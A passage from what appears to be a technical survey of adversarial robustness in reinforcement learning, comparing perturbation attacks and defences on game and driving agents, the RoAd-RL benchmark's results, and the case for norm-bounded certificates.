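| Grid, no attack | 7.35 | 7.45 | −687 |
| Grid, trained attackers | −612 | −564 | −435 |
| Square, no attack | 4.08 | 4.60 | 3.67 |
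| Square, search attack | −20.75 | −16.12 | 1.98 |
| CartPole, no attack | 500 | 418 | 500 |
| CartPole, search attack | 300 | 134 | 459 |

Under attack, PB-GT did little better than ordinary Q-learning on the grid and the square, and it did worse on CartPole. Most of the protection came from using the cautious rule during play. When Venkatesh and colleagues applied that rule to the values PB-GT had learned on the square, the return under the search attack rose from −17.01 to 1.86 in five training runs. On CartPole, the rule kept the score at 500 under the search attack even when applied to an ordinary agent's network without further training.

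The protection made each decision take between 2 and 34 times as long, depending on the task. On the grid, the cautious agent's return under attack was good only in comparison with the other agents', and it also did very badly without an attacker. It usually had three or four possible positions to consider, some of them next to a bomb, and about 70% of its episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps without reaching the gold or a bomb.

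The pessimistic agent's return on the grid also depended on the attacker, averaging −159 against attackers that could not see its list of possible states and −435 against attackers that could.

### Benchmarks

*RoAd-RL* tests 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence over 115,200 episodes, using Lunar Lander and the simulated highway. The table gives its area-under-the-curve scores for agents without a defence. A score of 1 means no average loss of return. The JSMA attack changes only the most influential inputs, here two at a time.

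| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

The same range of ε produced changes from a 41% loss to a 47% gain. The gains came from a PPO agent that had learned Lunar Lander badly, and *RoAd-RL* warns against calling that agent robust. The rows for SAC are also not directly comparable with the others, because the benchmark limits perturbations in the ℓ2 norm for agents with continuous actions and in the ℓ∞ norm for the rest.

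Some defences lowered the agent's result more than the attacks did. Averaging the last three observations raised the SAC agent's result under PGD in Lunar Lander from 0.590 to 0.752. But in the highway task, where the attacks had no measurable effect on the SAC agent, the same defence cut its result to about 0.54, and a filter that replaces suspicious observations cut it to between 0.15 and 0.17. A defence also changes the agent's observations, so it can change actions in ways that lower the return even when the attack does not.

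The benchmark shows that perturbation size need not predict return, but it does not record how many actions changed. The highway PPO agent's result of exactly 1.000 could mean that no action flipped or that the flips were harmless. *ARB4WM*'s similar measure has the same limitation. A benchmark has to report both changed actions and lost return to distinguish these cases, as Guo and colleagues did for DreamerV3. Venkatesh and colleagues also report both for their continuous square. They add that at least 47% of the states the agent visited had some permitted perturbation that would flip its action, while the untargeted attack flipped the action in 28%.

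*RoAd-RL*'s software can also report the average of the worst episodes and the rate of safety violations, which would show some of the risks that an average return does not show. But its published comparison of attacks and defences uses only the area under the curve.

### The case for keeping norms

Return-based methods still need a limit on the perturbation. An agent that relies on the screen could have no useful guarantee if an attacker could replace the whole image. Every certificate described here starts from a norm, because a norm defines "a small change" as a set of perturbations that a proof can cover. For instance, we can compute the smoothing formula using only B, σ and the agent's unattacked results, without knowing the game's rules.

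A norm is also easy to check and reproduce. Anyone can measure a perturbation's size from the original and altered frames, without running the agent. Two groups that use the same norm, input scale and ε allow the same perturbations of each frame. If they instead both preserve 60% of the reward, they may allow very different changes, because the permitted size depends on the agent, the state and the accuracy of a trained network.

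The protection covers only changes that are small under the chosen norm. Oikarinen and colleagues say their method does not yet address more realistic changes, such as changes in contrast and brightness. Brightening a screen by two grey levels exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of one grey level, so a certificate at that limit does not cover it, even though a person would not notice the difference.
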